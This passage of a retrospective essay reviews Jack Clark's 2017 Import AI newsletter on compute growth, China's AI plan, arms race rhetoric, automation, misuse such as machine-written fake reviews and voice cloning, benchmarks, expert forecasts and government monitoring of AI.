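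A week later he reported that the price of one of Amazon's large GPU machines had risen from $2 to $144 an hour just before the deadline for NIPS, the field's main conference. Clark warned that the deadline might not be the cause, since prices had also jumped in late April. The figures, which came from a startup founder's tweet, were auction prices for spare machines. Most researchers didn't have to pay $144, because Amazon also offered the same machine at a fixed price of $14.40 an hour. The auction price rose so far above that because some bidders' automatic limits had failed to stop them overpaying.

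Facebook's one-hour ImageNet training run, in Issue 46, was the most hopeful of the figures, but Clark relayed a comment from Twitter that most people could not easily get 256 GPUs.

The largest bills came from architecture search, in which software designs neural networks by training and testing many candidates. In Issue 53, Clark wrote that one Google search had used over 800 GPUs for more than two months. Google's researchers put it at 28 days. In Issue 67 he quoted figures for three later searches, which show how quickly the cost fell:

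| Search | GPUs | Days | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's early search | 800 | 28 | 22,400 |
| Google's search by simulated evolution | 250 | 11 | 2,750 |
| Google's cheaper search | 450 | 4 | 1,800 |
| DeepMind's search | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |

The last search used about one seventy-fifth of the GPU time of the first, though the comparison is rough because the chips and methods differed. In Issue 56, Clark had also covered a system from Edinburgh that could search on a single GPU with some loss of accuracy. Better algorithms reduced the computation needed for particular tasks, even as companies found new uses for every chip they could get.

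By December, Google was connecting 64 of its newest TPU units into a "pod". Clark noted in Issue 72 that one pod could do 11.5 petaflops, against 10.5 for the world's tenth-fastest supercomputer, though he admitted that the supercomputer was more general. The comparison also favored the pod because supercomputer rankings are based on more precise arithmetic.

### Was compute "more strategic" than data?

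In Issue 57, at the end of August, Clark wrote that data was crucial but that computers were "much more strategic" for AI development, especially in research that needed complex simulated environments. He quoted the investor Bill Joy, who compared a very big computer to a time warp because it lets its owner do things now that others will not be able to afford until perhaps a decade later.

The Dota 2 bot produced its own data as it played, so its makers didn't need to collect millions of human games, and they could generate more games by adding computers. Clark applied the same reasoning to other fields. In Issue 71, he called data "the lifeblood of AI" but expected researchers to create more and more of it in simulators. In the same issue, he described a trend towards spending money on electricity instead of people, as software took over the tedious job of tuning neural networks. He thought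 this was "broadly a good thing" because it freed researchers for harder work.

Clark had no measure of the overall trend in compute until May 2018, when OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, doubling about every three and a half months. If it had doubled every two years, the rate often associated with computer chips, it would have grown about sevenfold.

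Growth has continued since then, but more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. OpenAI's rate was equivalent to about elevenfold growth a year.

Clark was right that access to compute would shape the field, but he underrated the importance of data outside games and simulators. A language model cannot produce a record of what people know by playing against itself. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers with more compute should increase training text about as fast as model size.

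### Rodney Brooks on extrapolation

In Issue 59, Clark summarised an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who objected to this kind of forecasting altogether and listed common mistakes in predicting AI. One was "exponentialism", assuming that recent progress will continue at the same rate. Brooks thought Moore's Law, the long run of steady improvement in computer chips, had misled people into expecting similar laws elsewhere. He also thought people took an impressive first result, such as the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough, as a sign of an immediate boom, when engineers usually needed years to work out what a technology was good for.

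His warning about growth rates was partly right. Extending OpenAI's 2018 curve would have predicted far too much compute. But compute still grew exponentially, at four- or fivefold a year, and forecasters who expected the growth to stop were more wrong.

Brooks claimed that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to become widespread than people imagine. He was right about his own example, self-driving cars, since driverless taxis did not become an ordinary service in any city until the 2020s. Clark added an estimate he had once heard from the consultancy McKinsey, that a technology takes 8 to 18 years to get from the laboratory to use at scale. The Transformer took much less time. Google was using it in its search engine within two and a half years of the June 2017 paper, and ChatGPT followed three years after that.

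## How Clark wrote about policy, misuse and measurement

### China's plan and the "Sputnik moment"

Clark usually covered governments in short items between the research papers. In Issue 33, in March, he reported that China's premier, Li Keqiang, had promised to speed up research on AI and several other technologies. In *Import AI Newsletter 39*, he described a pedestrian crossing in Shenzhen where cameras recognised jaywalkers and displayed their pictures in public.

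In July, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan for China to keep pace with the leading AI countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In Issue 52, Clark wrote that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment." When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the United States responded by founding NASA and spending much more on science education. Clark thought DeepMind's victories at Go had helped provoke a similar response in Beijing. He added that the United States "consistently cuts its own science funding" and risked losing its technical lead.

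In Issue 44, Clark cited a New York Times report that China was increasing its AI spending partly in response to events like AlphaGo. Two months later, in Issue 52, he made a stronger version of the claim himself. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made the same comparison in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*.

The State Council had listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo probably added urgency to an existing policy rather than prompting it. The American half of Clark's comparison was weaker still. The Trump administration proposed deep cuts to science in 2017, but Congress rejected most of them and raised research spending the following year.

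Clark also used contest results to judge China's progress. Chinese teams won two of the three main categories in the last ImageNet contest, which he took as a sign of the country's investment. He warned in the same item that many organisations test their systems privately and enter contests only when they want publicity. The results therefore depend partly on who chose to enter.

### The "arms race"

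In Issue 55, Clark covered Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to analyse military intelligence with computer vision. He quoted an official, Colonel Drew Cukor, without naming him: "We are in an AI arms race". Cukor went on to say that the race was happening in industry, among the big internet companies. Without that context, the quotation sounds like a remark about China or Russia. Clark also wrote that the data came from signals intelligence, which normally means intercepted communications, but Maven's first job was to find objects in drone video.

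The rest of the item fits Cukor's meaning better. James Mattis, the defence secretary, had just toured Silicon Valley and told reporters that he saw many of the greatest advances in private companies. But when Google's part in Maven became public in 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest, and Google did not renew the contract.

Vladimir Putin's remark about ruling the world was plainly about states. In Issue 58, Clark gave it a mock "Everything Is Fine" award and noted that Putin also liked the idea of drones fighting proxy wars. Clark left out a milder part of the same talk, in which Putin said that he did not want anyone to monopolise AI and that Russia would share what it learned.

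Heather Roff, a political scientist, later criticized the arms race framing. Clark had introduced her to readers in Issue 59, when she was about to join DeepMind and had urged her colleagues to take AI seriously. In *The Frame Problem*, a 2019 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Roff argued that comparisons with an arms race are misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. She also thought such talk could make rivalry between states more dangerous.

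The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly for military reasons, which gives some support to calling AI development an "arms race". "Competition" is still a fair description. "Arms race" suggests that armies lead the work and pay for it, but private companies have done most of both.

Clark had proposed a remedy in June, before he wrote about Sputnik. Introducing an interview in China's National Science Review with Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher in Oregon, he wrote in Issue 46 that AI was becoming a tool of geopolitics and that "it's crucial that scientists stay connected with one another". Dietterich thought poor communication was the biggest obstacle to Chinese scientists having more influence. Internet connections between China and other countries were often so bad that international projects left Chinese researchers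 out.

### Uneven automation

Issue 48 carried several sweeping predictions about AI. Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, feared a third world war, and Kai-Fu Lee expected AI to destroy jobs on a wide scale. Clark then added his own worry that some industries would automate much faster than others.

Clark's argument started from the twentieth century, when American farms and factories came to need far fewer workers. Displaced workers could find jobs because other industries were growing and new ones, such as those around the car, were appearing. If only some industries adopt AI, he argued, they may end up employing a small number of highly paid specialists. He saw an early sign of this in technology companies, which paid very well but employed few people. Everyone else would work in industries that couldn't use the technology, and he called the growth of those industries "a real wildcard".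 If they stopped growing, the pay gap would widen and they would drag down the economy.

In Issue 61, he reported on a study of Germany from 1994 to 2014, which found that each industrial robot replaced about two manufacturing jobs, or roughly 275,000 in all, but that new jobs elsewhere made up for the loss. Most existing workers kept their jobs, some at lower pay, while companies created fewer factory jobs for young people. An American study in the same item found a larger effect, linking each robot to a loss of about 6.2 jobs in the surrounding area. The German results suggest that Clark was right to watch the rest of the economy, since it can absorb the losses. They also show that particular groups can be worse off even when total employment holds up.

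### Dual use

Export officials have long applied the term "dual use" to goods with both civilian and military uses. AI researchers apply it more broadly, to any work that could also help criminals, propagandists or repressive governments. The same image recognition software can sort holiday photos or track a protester, and the researcher who publishes it has little control over how people use it.

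Clark raised the problem of misuse in Issue 30, in February 2017, after reading about people in Middle Eastern war zones who had built gun turrets and small moving defences from cheap cameras, robots and software. He admitted that the machines were crude and that nobody knew how well they worked. But he was struck by "how rapidly tech can be repurposed and reapplied", and he asked researchers to remember this when they published papers and code.

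Two issues later, Clark discussed software that Facebook had trained to find signs of suicide risk in posts and alert its staff. He wrote that it seemed "an unalloyed social good" but was unnerved that the same method could pick out people with unusual political opinions. He thought Facebook's good intentions were no protection, because others could build the same thing.

### Fake reviews that people believed

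The clearest example came in September, in Issue 58. In the 2017 paper *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yuanshun Yao and colleagues at the University of Chicago trained a recurrent network on 4.1 million Yelp reviews to write restaurant reviews. "Crowdturfing" means paying crowds to post fake opinions. The network wrote one character at a time by predicting the next one. The researchers then replaced some of the food words to match each review to its target restaurant.

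One machine-written five-star review began "I love this place. I have been going here for years", which is as bland as many real reviews. Yao and colleagues asked hundreds of people to pick out the fakes. At the settings that worked best for the attacker, people caught only about 16% of them, and most of the reviews they marked as fake were real. Participants rated the machine's reviews 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.28 for human ones. Many of the fakes also got past software meant to detect them.

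The researchers proposed a defence in which a website could train a detector to look for differences in how often characters appear. A network of limited size cannot store every pattern in its training text, so its writing uses characters in slightly different proportions from human writing, even when the grammar and meaning seem normal. Clark found this credible but expected attackers to respond with larger models, which would take increasing amounts of computing power and skill. He suggested calling the contest Mutually Assured Intelligence Development, or MAID.

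He was right about the larger models, but the cost did not hold attackers back for long, because companies later offered powerful language models to anyone, cheaply or for free. AI-written text also became harder to detect. OpenAI released a detection tool in January 2023, reported that it caught only 26% of such text, and withdrew it six months later.

Clark saw the Yelp work as part of a trend towards "using off-the-shelf technologies for malicious purposes". He wrote that researchers would have to pay more attention to how people "can and will" abuse their work. He also mentioned that OpenAI, his employer, had recently trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews and that the model could write plausible ones. Three issues earlier, he had published a short story about a gang in 2024 that photographed mattresses and paid copywriters to invent complaints about them, a job the Chicago network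 could already do.

### Voices, faces and masks

In Issue 40, Clark covered voice cloning, in which software copies a particular person's voice. That spring Lyrebird, a Montreal startup, announced that it could imitate a voice from one minute of recorded speech. In Issue 43, Clark described an Oxford system that used a single photograph and a sound recording to make a video of the person speaking the recorded words. The faces were blurred and looked a little like a comic book, but he expected the technique to produce "compelling propaganda". He pointed out that it needed so little data that ordinary people could become targets as well as celebrities. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

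Surveillance systems described in research usually worked less well than the headlines suggested, and Clark gave the figures. In the title of Issue 58, he wrote that AI could make facial identification systems "see through masks". The system he described located 14 key points on a face and used them to identify the person. When people wore a cap, glasses and a scarf over the face, it identified them correctly about 55% of the time against plain backgrounds and 43% against complicated ones. The researchers had tested it on portrait-style photographs of people aged 18 to 30, who are much easier to identify that way than in a crowd at a protest. "So don't put down that protest wear just yet", Clark wrote. He thought such systems would need much larger datasets, and that protesters might switch to rigid masks.

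A week earlier, he had treated a Czech system for recognising people by their walk in the same way. He wrote that it worked "not hugely well", but he expected the components to improve because so many groups were working on them. These items hold up better than many of his policy items because he separated what a system could do from what it might lead to.

### "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

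In February 2018, Clark and 25 co-authors, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, the month of Clark's remark about war zones. It extended the concern he had expressed in single items to a whole field, with sections on digital, physical and political security. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, to make new ones possible, and to make attacks more precise and harder to trace. They made four main recommendations:

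- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse.
- Researchers should take dual use seriously, let it influence what they work on, and warn the people affected when they foresee harm.
- The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

They also suggested studying whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and share the riskiest results only with selected people. OpenAI, Clark's employer, tried this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but held back the full model, citing the danger of misuse.

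Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, publicly disagreed with Clark, arguing that AI had progressed through open publication and that OpenAI was spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing its results. Her objection is strongest when other groups can soon build the same system, because secrecy then hampers honest researchers and barely delays anyone else. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is consistent with both views, since the danger may have been exaggerated or the delay may have given people time to prepare.

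### Speech recognition and human parity

Clark liked to print a new result beneath the earlier ones. In Issue 57, he did this for speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The measure was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number left out, I the number added, and N the number of words spoken. A system that gets three words wrong, leaves one out and adds one in a 100-word passage has an error rate of 5%.

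| Date | Company | Error rate | Clark's footnote |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | IBM | 6.9% | |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.3% | |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9% | Microsoft claimed to match humans, but the measure proved inaccurate |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% | Microsoft claimed to match humans; wait for outside confirmation |

Transcription errors fell by about a quarter in 16 months. Microsoft had announced "human parity" twice, and Clark had explained why in Issue 33. Microsoft had put the human error rate at about 5.9%, while IBM put it at about 5.1%. The human error rate depends on who transcribes and how carefully they check, so a company could reach parity sooner by comparing its system with less accurate transcribers.

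Clark also called Switchboard flawed, without saying why. That year, IBM's researchers had pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appeared in the training recordings. A low error rate on Switchboard therefore did not show that a system would transcribe a new speaker equally well.

### What should follow ImageNet?

By March 2017 the organisers of ImageNet had announced that their contest would end. In Issue 35, Clark was sorry to lose "a simple, handy measure for AI progress". He also theorised that new datasets could be an early sign of progress, because researchers tend to build one when they sense that a problem has become solvable.

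In Issue 43, Clark suggested WebVision as a successor to ImageNet. It used ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so researchers could compare new results with old ones, but its 2.4 million images came straight from Google and Flickr, and many had wrong labels. Clark liked the messiness because it was closer to the real world.

Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, was less sure that anything could take its place. Clark asked her about it at a conference and reported in Issue 49 that she thought the field was moving in several directions and might have no single measure for a while. She insisted that "vision is not solved". Clark agreed that researchers were moving on to harder problems, such as working out how objects in a picture relate to one another. He still asked readers for suggestions in Issue 52 and mentioned VQA, a test in which software answers questions about images.

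Li's answer has held up. No later test has had ImageNet's standing, and popular ones soon become too easy for new systems. Researchers introduced GLUE, a set of language tasks, in 2018, and systems passed its estimate of human performance about a year later. Anyone who wants to follow AI over several years now has to combine results from many short-lived tests.

### What the experts expected

Another way to measure progress is to ask researchers what they expect. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 352 people who had published at two leading conferences. In Issue 45, Clark listed several forecasts and told readers to keep the "relatively small" sample in mind. Each forecast is the year by which the typical respondent gave AI an even chance of succeeding.

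| Task | Forecast, as Clark gave it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat people at StarCraft | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals by early 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active players that year, but did not reliably beat the very best |
| Write a decent high-school essay | 2026 | Achieved by early 2023 |
| Replace a retail salesperson | 2030 | Not achieved in ordinary shops |
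| Automate the work of an AI researcher | 2100 | Not complete, but AI does a growing share of research at leading laboratories |

Clark commented "How convenient!" on the last forecast, which now looks like one of the worst. The respondents also greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. They expected AI to take until about 2060 to produce research fit for the top journals, but AI systems were proving famous open conjectures by 2026. The forecasts for physical and social work have held up better.

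The survey's respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but thought it would take about 120 years to reach an even chance of automating every job. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do the jobs too, so much of the gap must come from the wording of the questions. Clark relayed both figures without comment. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the forecast for tasks had moved earlier, to 2047, and the gap was still there.

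### From the AI Index to government monitoring

Clark was also helping to collect measurements. In Issue 34, he said he tended to "harp on" the importance of studying AI's progress as a whole, and advertised for a project manager for the AI Index. He said he was one of the five people leading it, through his role at OpenAI.

Clark and four co-authors published the first AI Index report in November 2017. They found that the number of AI papers published each year had grown more than ninefold since 1996, and that about 14 times as many US startups were developing AI as in 2000. They also charted results on ImageNet and Switchboard, much as Clark did in the newsletter. They acknowledged that the report relied too heavily on American data, a serious gap in a year when many people were comparing the United States with China. The Index became a regular publication, and Clark later co-chaired its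 steering committee.

In Issue 51, in July, Clark reported in a single sentence that Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chairman, thought governments might want to track AI's abilities so they would be better prepared if they had to regulate it. Musk had argued this much more forcefully at a meeting of US state governors, where he called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Clark kept only the part about measurement, and his heading, "Government should monitor progress in AI", did not attribute the opinion to Musk.

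Clark made the case at length in 2021, when he and Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher at Cambridge, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that lawmakers react too slowly because they depend on companies and outside researchers for information. They wanted governments to pay for their own staff and tools to measure what AI systems can do and how deployed systems affect people, and suggested starting with small pilot projects. Clark had co-founded Anthropic by then, so he was proposing oversight of his own industry, in a form less restrictive than licensing or bans.

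Part of this proposal now exists. In 2023 Britain set up an institute to test advanced models, and the United States followed with its own. Both have relied largely on companies agreeing to give them access. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ calculations to notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself and fine companies that break the rules. Governments have made less progress on the other half of the proposal, and their figures on how AI affects people after its release remain patchy.
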